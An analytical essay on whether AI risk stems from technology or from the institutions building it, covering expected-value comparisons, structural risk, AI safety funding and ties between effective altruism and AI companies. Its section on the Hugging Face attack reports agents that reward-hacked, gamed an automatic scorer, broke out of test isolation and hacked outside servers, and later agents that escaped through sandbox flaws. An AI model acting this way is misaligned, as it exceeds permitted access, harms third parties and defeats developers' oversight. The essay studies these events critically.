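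Suppose that a funder can spend the same sum on alignment research or on a political campaign to restrain the AI companies. All the numbers here are invented. The research would cut the risk of extinction by 1 in a million. The campaign has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, and success would cut the risk by 2 percentage points. It also has a 1 in 5,000 chance of provoking a backlash that adds half a percentage point. The campaign's expected effect is the benefit minus the harm:

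(1/10,000 × 2/100) − (1/5,000 × 0.5/100) = 2 in a million − 1 in a million = 1 in a million

The options tie. The table shows what happens when the funder changes one assumption at a time. The figures are reductions in extinction risk, in parts per million, except in the backlash column, which shows an increase.

| Changed assumption | Benefit of campaign | Backlash | Campaign overall | Research | Better option |
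|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Tie |
| Campaign has a 1 in 5,000 chance of success | 4 | 1 | 3 | 1 | Campaign |
| Campaign has a 1 in 20,000 chance of success | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Research |
| Success cuts the risk by only 1 point | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Research |
| Backlash has a 1 in 2,500 chance | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | Research |
| Backlash adds only a quarter of a point | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | Campaign |
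| Research cuts the risk by 3 in a million | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | Research |
| Research carries the same risk of backfiring as the campaign | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Campaign |

The campaign's overall value depends most on its chance of success and the size of the resulting cut. Doubling either one triples that value, and halving either one reduces it to zero. The last row matters because comparisons like this often include a downside for political action but not for research. Research could also backfire, for instance by helping companies sell dangerous systems sooner.

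The number of future people doesn't affect a funder's choice between two ways of preventing extinction. Bostrom's 10⁵² possible lives make extinction a higher priority than malaria, but they would multiply the value of both options equally.

The funder would struggle to estimate any of these inputs. The 1 in 10,000 is the chance that her money changes the outcome, not the chance that the campaigners win. A bill might already have a 30 per cent chance of passing, and her grant might raise this to 30.01 per cent. She would need a record of tens of thousands of similar grants to learn from experience whether the true increase was 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 5,000, yet that difference is enough to make the campaign clearly the better option rather than an equally good one.

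History provides rough guidance at best. Chappell suggests that someone who thinks civil rights activism greatly improved society could cite its record to support similar activism today, though he says such estimates are highly uncertain. Dietz mentions that Hillary Clinton lost the 2016 presidential election despite outspending Donald Trump by about $370 million. Her defeat shows that money doesn't guarantee a political result, but it doesn't show how much the money improved her chances.

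The research figure is no more reliable. If the risk of extinction from AI is 5 per cent, and $1 billion of safety work removes a hundredth of it, as Kosonen assumes, then about $2 million buys a reduction of 1 in a million. But nobody has observed a catastrophe that alignment research prevented, so her estimate of a hundredth is a guess. The calculation also assumes that the effect rises in proportion to spending, the sort of assumption that Broi questions.

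Premise 2 is that the danger comes from institutions, and the 2 percentage points depend on how much of it does. If little of it does, the campaign might win and still achieve hardly anything.

Syme concludes that nobody can choose between charity and revolution without a contestable view of how societies change. An early draft of his article contained a rough calculation, which he removed after reviewers found it at odds with his defence of qualitative evidence. The commenter who had criticised socialism thought that deciding with made-up numbers was better than deciding with none, because the numbers make the assumptions explicit. The AI example supports both Syme and the commenter. The arithmetic shows where two funders disagree, but they would have to argue about politics and technology to settle it.

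A funder could also decide that such small, uncertain probabilities don't justify spending money. Chappell says that someone who is truly clueless about an action's consequences has little reason to take it, and that passing up the chance to save a life for such a gamble would be hard to defend. He is discussing anti-capitalist revolution, but the point applies equally to a speculative research programme. If a donor finds the guesses about research and campaigning both worthless, parity between them gives her no reason to fund either, and she could go back to buying bed nets.

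Freiman suggests that effective altruists might test longtermist political reforms on a small scale, though he says nobody knows whether this would do more good than their current projects. Trial campaigns on AI would at least show how legislators respond and how strongly the companies resist. But if Broi is right about thresholds, a trial campaign might fail only because it was too small.

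## Does the danger lie in the technology or in the institutions that build it?

A campaign to restrain AI companies can remove only the danger that the companies, their markets and their governments create. Premise 2 of the systemic change objection is that these institutions create much of the danger from AI. The opposing view is that advanced AI is dangerous mainly because nobody knows how to control it, so changing who owns the laboratory would do little to reduce the danger.

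### Accidents, misuse and structure

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, complain that most discussions sort the dangers of AI into misuse and accidents. Using AI to fake a video of a politician is misuse. An accident happens when a system does something its makers didn't intend, as when a self-driving car misreads the road and hits somebody. Both labels describe the last step before the harm, so they suggest remedies aimed at a bad user or a careless engineer.

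Zwetsloot and Dafoe add structural risk, which arises from competition, incentives or the distribution of power, without any single accident or malicious act. Their example is the railways of 1914. On a well-known interpretation that historians still dispute, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped turn largely defensive decisions into a war. The trains worked as intended and nobody misused them. A cause is probably structural if the risk would have stayed about the same had one person behaved differently.

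AI might create structural risk by changing the situation that decision-makers face. If it helped one state track another's missiles and submarines, the second state might strike first in a crisis because it feared losing its ability to retaliate. The resulting nuclear war needn't involve any AI weapons.

Existing structures can also make AI itself more dangerous. In early 2018 one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian. Commentators at first blamed its vision system, but investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared an oversensitive one would make the car look bad next to competitors' cars, and because they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing their unit. Better engineers might have helped, but they would have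 faced the same pressure.

Calling AI risk "structural" can work against critics who want to hold companies responsible. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, commented on the post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* that the word suggests no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. He pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. Similarly, a company that cuts corners under competitive pressure is still responsible for doing so.

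Structure in this sense also includes rivalry between states, which Zwetsloot and Dafoe think is harder to fix than rivalry between companies. Legislatures and courts can impose rules on companies, but no comparable authority governs states. Nationalising every AI company would therefore leave military competition in place. Longtermists also recognised structural causes without prompting from the left. Dafoe was then running a centre for AI governance within Bostrom's institute at Oxford, and he and Zwetsloot thanked OpenAI for institutional support.

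### Losing influence without a rebellion

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could permanently lose control of their societies even if no AI system ever rebelled. It applies "alignment" to institutions as well as machines, so an economy or a state is aligned to the extent that it gives people what they want.

People keep institutions aligned partly through deliberate acts such as voting, striking and choosing what to buy. They also do so unintentionally, because institutions depend on their work. A woman can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas want her money, and she has money because somebody wants her labour. In the United States, consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending, and workers have received about 60 per cent of national income for over a century.

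Suppose that AI does most jobs better and more cheaply than people. Firms that insist on human oversight of every decision lose business to firms that don't. Unless governments redistribute income on an unprecedented scale, most people lose their main source of money, and businesses have less reason to make what those people want. In the milder case, people remain comfortable but have less and less influence over what the economy produces. In the severe case, AI systems outcompete people for land and energy, and people struggle to afford necessities.

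Something similar could happen to governments, which need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve as soldiers. Even a dictator has to worry that the army will refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues compare a government funded by AI profits to one funded by oil revenue, which can neglect its citizens because it doesn't need their taxes. Protest and revolution would be much less effective if machines also did the policing. Elections might continue, but politicians would risk less by ignoring voters.

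Culture has had a similar safeguard. A harmful ideology needs living followers, so one that ruins its followers' communities tends to disappear with them. AI systems that write, select and pass on ideas could keep such an ideology going without human followers.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that if the economy no longer needed people, relying on even a healthy state to rescue them would shift the burden of supporting them from the economy to the state. If the government paid everyone an income from AI wealth, people could buy coffee again, but they would depend on the government while it depended less on them. Companies could also spend their growing profits lobbying against any policy that slowed the replacement of workers.

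This argument is a chain of plausible mechanisms rather than an observed trend, and it depends on AI replacing most human work. The comparison with oil states is suggestive but incomplete. Norway earns a great deal from oil and is still a democracy, but it also still taxes its workers, so it doesn't show what would happen if hardly anyone had a job. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has ever seen a society that could do without human labour.

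If they are right, aligning individual AI systems isn't enough, which supports premise 2. But the institutions they worry about include democratic governments, and a state that owned its AI would also be tempted to replace officials and soldiers with machines. They also say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing this. Critics can use the argument to show that technical work is incomplete, but not that their own proposals would supply what is missing.

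### Whether economic growth is to blame

O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, trace the danger to an economy organised around endless growth. They belong to the post-growth school, which holds that rich countries should stop pursuing a larger GDP and aim for wellbeing within environmental limits. They argue that developers can hardly align AI with human values while the economy they work in is misaligned with those values. Competition, profit and speed drive AI development, and all three conflict with safety. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, who expects AI to enrich a small minority and leave the majority worse off, and blames "the capitalist system" rather than the technology.

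Hinton was talking about jobs and profits there, not about losing control of machines. The paper's argument linking growth to loss of control is weaker. O'Neill and colleagues say that developing human-level AI in a growth economy would mean training it to pursue exponential growth. Taken literally, this is doubtful, since companies train models to predict text and complete tasks, not to raise GDP. More plausibly, companies chasing growth spend too little time on safety. But a country with a stagnant economy might also rush development if its military felt threatened.

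The paper's remedies support premise 2 better than its diagnosis does. O'Neill and colleagues want limits on the resources that AI consumes, and systems that aim for enough instead of the maximum. They would treat AI as a commons and favour tools that extend people's abilities over agents that act on their own. They accept that technical alignment currently has no solution, but a society that built mainly tools would have less need for one. The size of the technical problem therefore depends partly on what institutions choose to build.

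### Four possible futures

A thought experiment can separate the two sources of danger. Suppose that technical alignment is either solved or unsolved, and that AI is controlled either by a few firms or by public bodies whose leaders voters can remove. The table shows the main danger that remains in each case.

| | A few firms control AI | Accountable public bodies control AI |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment unsolved | Systems may escape control, and each firm has a reason to hurry | Systems may escape control, and rival states may still give a reason to hurry |
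| Alignment solved | Systems obey their owners, whose interests may conflict with everyone else's | Systems obey the state, which may come to need its citizens less |

If alignment research succeeds without political reform, AI systems will obey owners who are not accountable to the public. Those owners can dismiss their workers and perhaps, with enough obedient machines, seize power outright. Political reform without alignment is also insufficient. Voters can dismiss the head of the AI agency, but that won't help if the agency has built a system that nobody can switch off. Even with both, malicious users and hostile states remain. So does the burden-shifting that Kulveit and colleagues describe, since a state that starts out accountable may not stay accountable once it can manage without its citizens.

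The thought experiment also shows why it is hard to say how much of the danger comes from institutions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent with neither reform nor alignment research, 4 per cent with reform alone, 5 per cent with alignment research alone and 2 per cent with both. Reform alone removes 6 percentage points and alignment research alone removes 5, but together they remove 8 rather than 11, because some catastrophes need both an uncontrollable system and a developer in a hurry, so either kind of work would prevent them. On these numbers, much of the danger comes from institutions and much of it also comes from the technology.

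The value of each kind of work could also depend on the other. An owner who can't trust his machines can't use them to dominate anyone, so solving alignment might make private control more dangerous. If the chance of catastrophe in the bottom left were 9 per cent instead of 5, alignment research alone would lower the risk by 1 percentage point, political reform alone would still lower it by 6, and the two together would still lower it by 8. Research would then lower the risk by twice as much after reform as without it. Nobody knows which set of numbers is closer to the truth, though knowing would help a funder a good deal in deciding where to spend her money.

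### What caused the attack on Hugging Face

The best-documented case in which AI agents escaped a company's control is the attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure whether GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model could exploit software flaws. It intended to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI connected the attack to its agents on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

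Part of the explanation is technical. OpenAI blames reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward in a way its developer didn't intend. The company says this occurs in all current frontier language models. In one training task, an agent was supposed to recreate a program without seeing it. The agent broke into the place where the original was stored and copied it. It received the reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. This sort of cheating became more common during training.

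Many of the ExploitGym tasks also appear to have been impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22 per cent) had never been solved by any model, yet these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions online. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues to how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. The researchers' investigation did not cover how training produced this behaviour, so outsiders have only OpenAI's account of that.

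OpenAI's own conduct also contributed. In late May, a team at the company saw an agent using a message board and found cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised that the run needn't stop. The agents' activity then knocked out a shared software store. OpenAI took the store offline on 5 July, made some repairs and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. Agents were on the internet again the next day. OpenAI says the monitoring system it has since deployed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings.

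Competitive pressure is the cause that matters most to critics of capitalism, but there is little published evidence about it. Nobody has explained publicly why OpenAI restarted the tests so soon. Its managers may have feared falling behind Anthropic or Google, or they may have thought the repairs were good enough. OpenAI wrote that its report focused on technical lessons and that it was reviewing its response procedures separately. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at the company and worked from seven agreed questions, none about deadlines, budgets or rivals. OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report, and to protect its intellectual property it removed some details of how the research model was trained and used. Commercial secrecy therefore limited what outsiders could learn, whether or not commercial pressure helped cause the attack.

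The Uber investigators got further because they found out why the engineers had switched off the brake. METR has called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, investigators would ask whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would work. To test premise 2, they would also have to ask managers what they thought the company would lose by delaying.

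Models from Anthropic and Meta also hacked real systems, but this doesn't settle whether the danger lies in the technology or in the institutions. The companies may all have the same problem because they use similar training methods, or because they are in the same race. Testing this would require comparing them with a frontier laboratory that wasn't racing, but every frontier laboratory is in the race.

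### What the pauses showed

OpenAI's response gives some evidence about how much competition constrains a company. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, said the company had paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks, citing the attack and early signs that Astra, its next model, might have critical hacking abilities. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company held back certain larger runs for longer and restarted the largest on 28 August under new safety requirements. The company said the new safeguards had come at "great cost", as Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported. Outside experts estimated that computing for the investigation alone cost $4 million to $15 million.

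In September another research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models, this time for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI set teams of agents to break out of its test environments, and the agents reached the internet through previously unknown flaws. It fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had separately found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review. OpenAI told them that it had repaired the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

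These pauses count against the view that competition makes it impossible for a company to stop. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that OpenAI might be the first leading developer to commit to slowing one of its own models because of its hacking abilities. But both pauses came after an escape, lasted only weeks and ended when OpenAI chose. Anthropic provides better evidence that competition can weaken a safety commitment. It had promised to pause training if its models outgrew its ability to control them, but it withdrew the promise in February 2026, partly because rivals might carry on while it stopped. This doesn't show that competition caused any of the break-ins.

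The September escape can be interpreted either way. People who blame the technology will say that OpenAI stopped, spent heavily on safeguards and still couldn't contain its models. Those who blame the institutions will reply that two weeks was too little time, and that only a company in a race would have thought it was enough.

### Whether a public laboratory would do better

If a government agency had run the same tests and trained its models with the same rewards, the models would probably have learned the same tricks, because public funding doesn't fix a faulty reward. Its staff could also have misjudged the June alarm, since public bodies have schedules and reputations to protect too. NASA, a public agency, launched the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 after engineers at one of its contractors had warned that the cold might damage the seals.

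A public developer could still have waited longer before restarting the tests, or decided not to build such persistent agents. Removing every rival would make waiting even easier, but a single developer would have no comparable laboratory to check its results against, and customers could not switch to another developer if it behaved badly. One country's public laboratory would also have rivals abroad unless governments agreed to limit what they built.

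How much the extra time would improve safety depends on the technical problem. If alignment can be solved with another ten years of research, a developer that is free to wait could avoid most of the danger. If it can't be solved, waiting only postpones the danger, and safety requires a decision never to build the most capable systems. Institutions matter a good deal in both cases, so premise 2's claim that much of the danger comes from them is plausible. But nobody has measured how much. Even an accountable public laboratory could lose control of what it built if it went ahead without solving alignment.

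## What AI safety money and careers go towards

If both AI technology and the institutions that build it are dangerous, it matters how funders divide their money between work on each. Premise 3 of the systemic change objection is that people who choose work by marginal reasoning mostly choose technical fixes and elite research that leave the institutions unchanged. Funders publish enough about their grants to test part of this premise, but not enough to calculate the exact split.

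### What the largest funder pays for

What AI safety money and careers go towards depends largely on Coefficient Giving, which gives far more than any other funder. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), published by Manifund, a crowdfunding platform for AI safety projects, puts Coefficient's AI safety giving in 2025 at $409 million. The other funders with a 2025 figure in the bulletin gave about $157 million in total. Some of this money may be counted twice, because funders also give to one another.

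Coefficient Giving says it committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding, and expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026 (*We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, 2026). Fieldbuilding means recruiting and training people and helping new organisations to start. Coefficient gave just over $1 billion to all its causes in 2025 (Berger, *2025 Letter from the CEO*, 2026), so about a third went to this work.

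The largest recent grants went to research organisations. Resolution, a new alignment research group, received $160 million, and Redwood Research is to receive more than $70 million over two years. Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress, received $68 million over three years. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a policy think tank, received $11.5 million over two years, according to the grant notice copied in Longterm Wiki's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy*. In 2019 the funder made a larger policy grant of $55 million over five years to found the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University.

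Coefficient's 2026 post has no total for policy, which other teams handle, including a new one for American AI policy. Coefficient Giving's *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026) announced in July that Watney, who co-founded a Washington think tank, would build that team.

The public database is incomplete, so adding up individual grants doesn't solve the problem. Manifund found $324.3 million of grants for 2025 under Coefficient's AI fund, less than the $351 million Coefficient says it committed that year to technical work, security and fieldbuilding alone. The database is also missing the grants to Resolution and Redwood.

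### How the labels change the answer

Open Philanthropy's 2025 grant list, *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, published before the organization was renamed Coefficient Giving, lists grants to mathematicians, governance institutes and lobbyists under one heading. It gives amounts for 24 grants, totaling $27.9 million. The table sorts them by title.

| Kind of work | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
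| Governance and policy | $9.1m | 33% |
| Research on AI trends and impacts | $7.7m | 28% |
| Technical research and training | $5.6m | 20% |
| Advocacy | $2.9m | 10% |
| Policy fellowship | $0.5m | 2% |
| Hard to place from the title | $2.1m | 8% |

In this classification, governance gets more than technical work. But the research on trends, which consists of one grant to Epoch and one to a group at MIT, could reasonably count as technical because it measures AI systems. Technical work would then have 48 per cent. The sample is also small, about a twelfth of what the database shows for the year, and includes none of the very large alignment grants. It shows that the funder pays for governance, but not how it divides its money overall.

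A broader dataset, *A Genealogy of AI Safety* (2026), has a similar difficulty. It lists about $764 million of grants from foundations and governments between 2005 and June 2026. Governance and technical safety received fairly similar amounts in 2023, at $18.4 million and $24.6 million. However, fieldbuilding is the largest category over the whole period, at $326.1 million, partly because it includes large government programmes such as Britain's AI taskforce. The dataset also has limited coverage of recent years. It lists about $335 million from all funders between 2024 and mid-2026, less than Coefficient alone says it committed in 2025.

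Fieldbuilding could belong on either side, depending on what the recruits go on to do. The Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator trains programmers for technical alignment jobs, but its £845,790 grant was filed by the funder under "capacity building" (Longterm Wiki, *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator*). Scholarships for people entering AI policy are filed under "AI" (Longterm Wiki, *Study and Training Related to AI Policy Careers*). Counting only grants labelled "AI" therefore misses some alignment training and includes some policy training.

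Work on concentrated power is even harder to find. Manifund lists $200,000 for Forethought, a research group that has written about AI-enabled autocracies, and $85,000 for a feature film about gradual disempowerment. Both amounts are much smaller than the $160 million for alignment.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund might be an exception. It gave about $34 million in 2025, 86 per cent of it to AI, according to *SFF 2025 Funding by Cause Area* (2025). Its main donor, Jaan Tallinn, lists speed limits, liability laws and off-switches among his priorities, all of which would restrict AI companies. In 2026 the fund recommended $63.1 million in grants, including $31.2 million through a "Freedom" track, for which it had expected to distribute $2–4 million. But some of that $31.2 million may not be for challenging corporate power, since the track's name is little evidence of what its grantees do.

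### AlgorithmWatch's $336 million

Critics have not always used these labels carefully. In their position paper for AlgorithmWatch, Loi and colleagues write that Open Philanthropy has directed $336 million to "AI safety research focused on alignment". Their footnote cites a forum post, which estimates that the funder had spent $336 million on AI safety in total since it began, about 12 per cent of its giving. The post doesn't say that all of this went to alignment. The funder's AI heading also covers governance and advocacy, and if the total includes the CSET grant, that grant makes up about a sixth of it.

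The figure was also out of date. Coefficient Giving says it committed a total of $519 million to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and 2025. Loi and colleagues would have done better to use that number, because it comes from the funder and excludes policy, though it isn't an alignment total either.

### Who works in the field

Staff appear to be split more evenly between technical and non-technical work than the largest grants are. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in September 2025, and about 500 on policy, governance and advocacy. In 2022 the same author had counted 300 and 100. The non-technical share therefore rose from 25 to 45 per cent in three years.

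The author estimated each organisation's staff from its website, LinkedIn and published work, and admits that the final numbers are intuitive guesses. The later count includes more organisations, so some of the apparent growth may come from better searching. One reader estimated from past revisions that the true technical figure might be 50 to 100 per cent higher. Another thought that dozens of organisations were missing. The 500 include both people who write papers about regulation and people who campaign for it.

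In *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues examine how people come to join the field. They call it an "epistemic community", meaning a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge, and ask which practices keep it going. They analyse four of its activities: building a community through web forums and career advice, forecasting AI progress, publishing safety research, and running prize competitions.

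In their introduction, Ahmed and colleagues imagine a computer science student who wants to act ethically. She joins a student group, reads Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and finds forums where people discuss how to do the most good. She then chooses a career in AI risk, takes a job building language models, and spends her evenings reading safety papers posted on the same forums. Ahmed and colleagues argue that recruitment and research reinforce each other in this way. As members move into companies, universities and policy organisations, they bring the community's ideas with them and gain a lasting influence on public debate about AI.

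This helps explain how people who now work in quite different places came to agree on which problems matter most. It is weaker as evidence for premise 3. Ahmed and colleagues chose to study one community closely rather than examine rival ones such as AI ethics in depth, so their study can't show that AI safety recruits in an unusual way. Other fields, such as economics, also have seminars, prizes and mentors. The study also doesn't establish how many recruits end up in technical jobs, and the field has changed since. In the 2022 count, technical staff outnumbered the rest by three to one.

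### Policy fellowships

Some recruits go into government. A policy fellowship typically selects people with technical knowledge, teaches them how government works, and pays them to spend about a year in a legislator's office, an agency or a think tank. The host gets an expert at little cost, and the fellow gets experience that may lead to a permanent job. Open Philanthropy gave $461,069 in 2025 to Training for Good, partly for a fellowship in European technology policy. Longview Philanthropy's *Join 2000 People Donating Through the ECF* (2025) says groups Longview funds use "talent pipelines" to build government capacity in AI.

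Loi and colleagues see a direct channel of influence from effective altruist organisations to the people who make AI policy. They give the example of Max Katz, whom Open Philanthropy's Technology Policy Fellowship placed with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich later became one of four senators who led the Senate's work on AI policy through a series of forums in 2023 and 2024.

The sequence of events doesn't show that Katz's placement contributed to Heinrich's selection. Heinrich had co-founded the Senate's AI caucus in 2019, three years before Katz arrived, so he was an obvious choice anyway. Congressional fellowships also exist outside effective altruism. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has placed scientists in Congress since 1973.

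The objection to elite influence still holds despite these points, and it would hold even if every fellow were honest and gave excellent advice. Legislators rely on their staff for technical subjects, so a foundation that pays for fellows helps decide which experts they hear from, and it can do this without persuading any voters. Warehouse workers whose employer monitors them with AI have an interest in the same laws, but few could pay for someone to work in a senator's office.

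### Why campaigns get so little

Longtermists can defend their emphasis on technical work by saying that others neglected it. On the count above, about 300 people worldwide worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2022. By 2025, OpenAI alone had around 3,000 employees, most of whom were not doing safety research. If nobody else would pay for alignment research, a funder looking for where extra money would do the most good had good reason to fund it.

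That defence has become weaker. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* attributes $159 million of grants to Britain's AI Security Institute alone, and AI companies fund their own safety research. As governments and companies take on more of the technical work, the same marginal reasoning should make a longtermist look harder at work those funders won't support. AI companies, for example, are unlikely to pay for campaigns to restrict them.

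Another explanation is that the organisations are small. The 500 non-technical staff worked at 49 organisations, or about ten at each. Ten people can brief a parliamentary committee or draft a model law, but they can't organise a mass movement. However, an organisation's size depends partly on its funders. Coefficient Giving made its largest ever AI safety grant to a new organisation, so it could fund a new campaign group on a similar scale if it wanted to. It says it is limited more by staff time than by money. This may favour alignment laboratories, since one grant of $160 million takes less work than eighty grants of $2 million.

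Money might not produce a movement. Trade unions and civil rights groups drew their strength from members, and if one billionaire paid for a campaign, its opponents would call it a front. Some critics of effective altruism would find this hard to dispute. Crary, for example, wants to keep private money out of politics, so she can't also complain that Coefficient spends too little on political campaigns.

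Public campaigning has nevertheless grown since 2023. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest alignment organisations, turned from technical research to communications and policy in 2024. Non-technical staff numbers began to rise faster around 2023. The 2025 grant list includes $2.3 million for Global Shield, which lobbies governments on catastrophic risks. Longview Philanthropy called American policy advocacy underfunded and said it had supported such work in 2025.

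Groups that confront the companies directly have had more trouble getting funded. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient of refusing her group money because it serves Anthropic's interests. Coefficient is Transformer's main funder. A refusal alone doesn't prove that motive, since Coefficient turns down many proposals. Manifund reports that the corporation that runs the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant rounds has said it doesn't want to recommend work that would foreseeably inflame and coarsen public debate about AI. The corporation also refuses money to groups that advocate violence, and few people would object to that. But almost any effective campaign against a powerful industry makes somebody angry, so a cautious funder could use the rule about inflaming debate to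 exclude most such campaigns.

Premise 3 is therefore about right on who receives the money. Technical work probably gets most of it in 2026, though only a little over half of the staff. Technical work, policy research and fellowships (critics would call the last two elite work) together leave a small share for public campaigns and less for work on concentrated power. The premise's claim that all this leaves institutions unchanged is much less secure. Several hundred people now work on AI law and policy, and whether the changes they seek are systemic depends on how those changes would affect the companies.

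## Financial and staffing ties to frontier AI companies

Premise 4 of the systemic change objection is that work on AI catastrophe strengthens the companies that drive the danger. Critics often begin with the money and people that connect effective altruism to those companies. The main ties began with a 2017 grant to OpenAI. Since Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026, they have included promises worth more than $100 billion.

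### From a grant to OpenAI to shares in Anthropic

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, granted OpenAI $30 million over three years. OpenAI was then a nonprofit, so Open Philanthropy received no shares. The grant came with a seat on OpenAI's board for Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy and had earlier co-founded GiveWell. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership with OpenAI rather than from the money. Its announcement disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, advised Open Philanthropy and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

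Amodei became OpenAI's vice president for research and wrote most of its charter, which commits the company to developing AI safely, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*. In 2021 he and six other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. Its president, Daniela Amodei, was by then married to Karnofsky, who left OpenAI's board that year. Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy and then at CSET, the Georgetown centre founded with Open Philanthropy's money, joined the board a few months later. In November 2023 she and three other directors dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. OpenAI reinstated him five days later after pressure from Microsoft and its own staff, and Toner left the board.

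Anthropic's first investors included two of the largest donors to AI safety. Jaan Tallinn led its first funding round, which raised $124 million in May 2021. Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune pays for most of Coefficient's grants, also took part. In April 2022 Anthropic raised another $580 million, of which about $500 million came from FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange run by Sam Bankman-Fried. He was a vocal effective altruist who said he had gone into finance to make money to give away, as The Standard recounts. FTX collapsed that November, and a court later sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison for fraud. FTX's bankruptcy administrators sold its Anthropic shares in 2024 for about $1.3 billion.

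Much larger investors followed, and by May 2024 Amazon had invested $4 billion and Google $2 billion, according to Observer's *The Case for Investing in Responsible A.I* (2024). The leaders of the Ford Foundation and Omidyar Network, two funders outside effective altruism, wrote the article and announced in it that they had also bought Anthropic shares. The Ford Foundation also supports the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against the present harms of AI. The 2021 and 2022 rounds make up half a per cent of the $141.1 billion that Anthropic had raised by June 2026, a total that the blogger thezvi takes from the company's prospectus in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

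Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved their stake in Anthropic into an undisclosed nonprofit in 2025, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, Associated Press, 2026). A spokesperson said this was to avoid profiting from it. Forbes valued the stake at $500 million in November 2025 and later put it at no more than 0.8 per cent of the company, according to Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted*. At the $1.5 trillion valuation Anthropic reached on listing, 0.8 per cent would be worth $12 billion, compared with the more than $8 billion Coefficient has directed to all its causes since 2014.

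### Staff, trustees and relatives

People from effective altruist organisations have also helped govern Anthropic. Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI governance at Open Philanthropy, sat on its board until 2024. Anthropic created a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company and now elect a majority of the board. In December 2023 at least two trustees had connections to effective altruism, according to TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*. They were Christiano, who had founded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began as a team, and Zachary Robinson, now head of the Centre for Effective Altruism. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* names the current chair as Neil "Buddy" Shah, a global health executive. He was once a managing director at GiveWell.

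Karnofsky joined Anthropic in 2025. He led the rewrite that removed the promise to pause training from the company's safety policy. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had written about AI risk at Open Philanthropy, moved to Anthropic in late 2025. Early in 2026, nearly 30 Anthropic employees, including three recruiters, registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco. Transformer reports that this was more than twice the combined number from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab.

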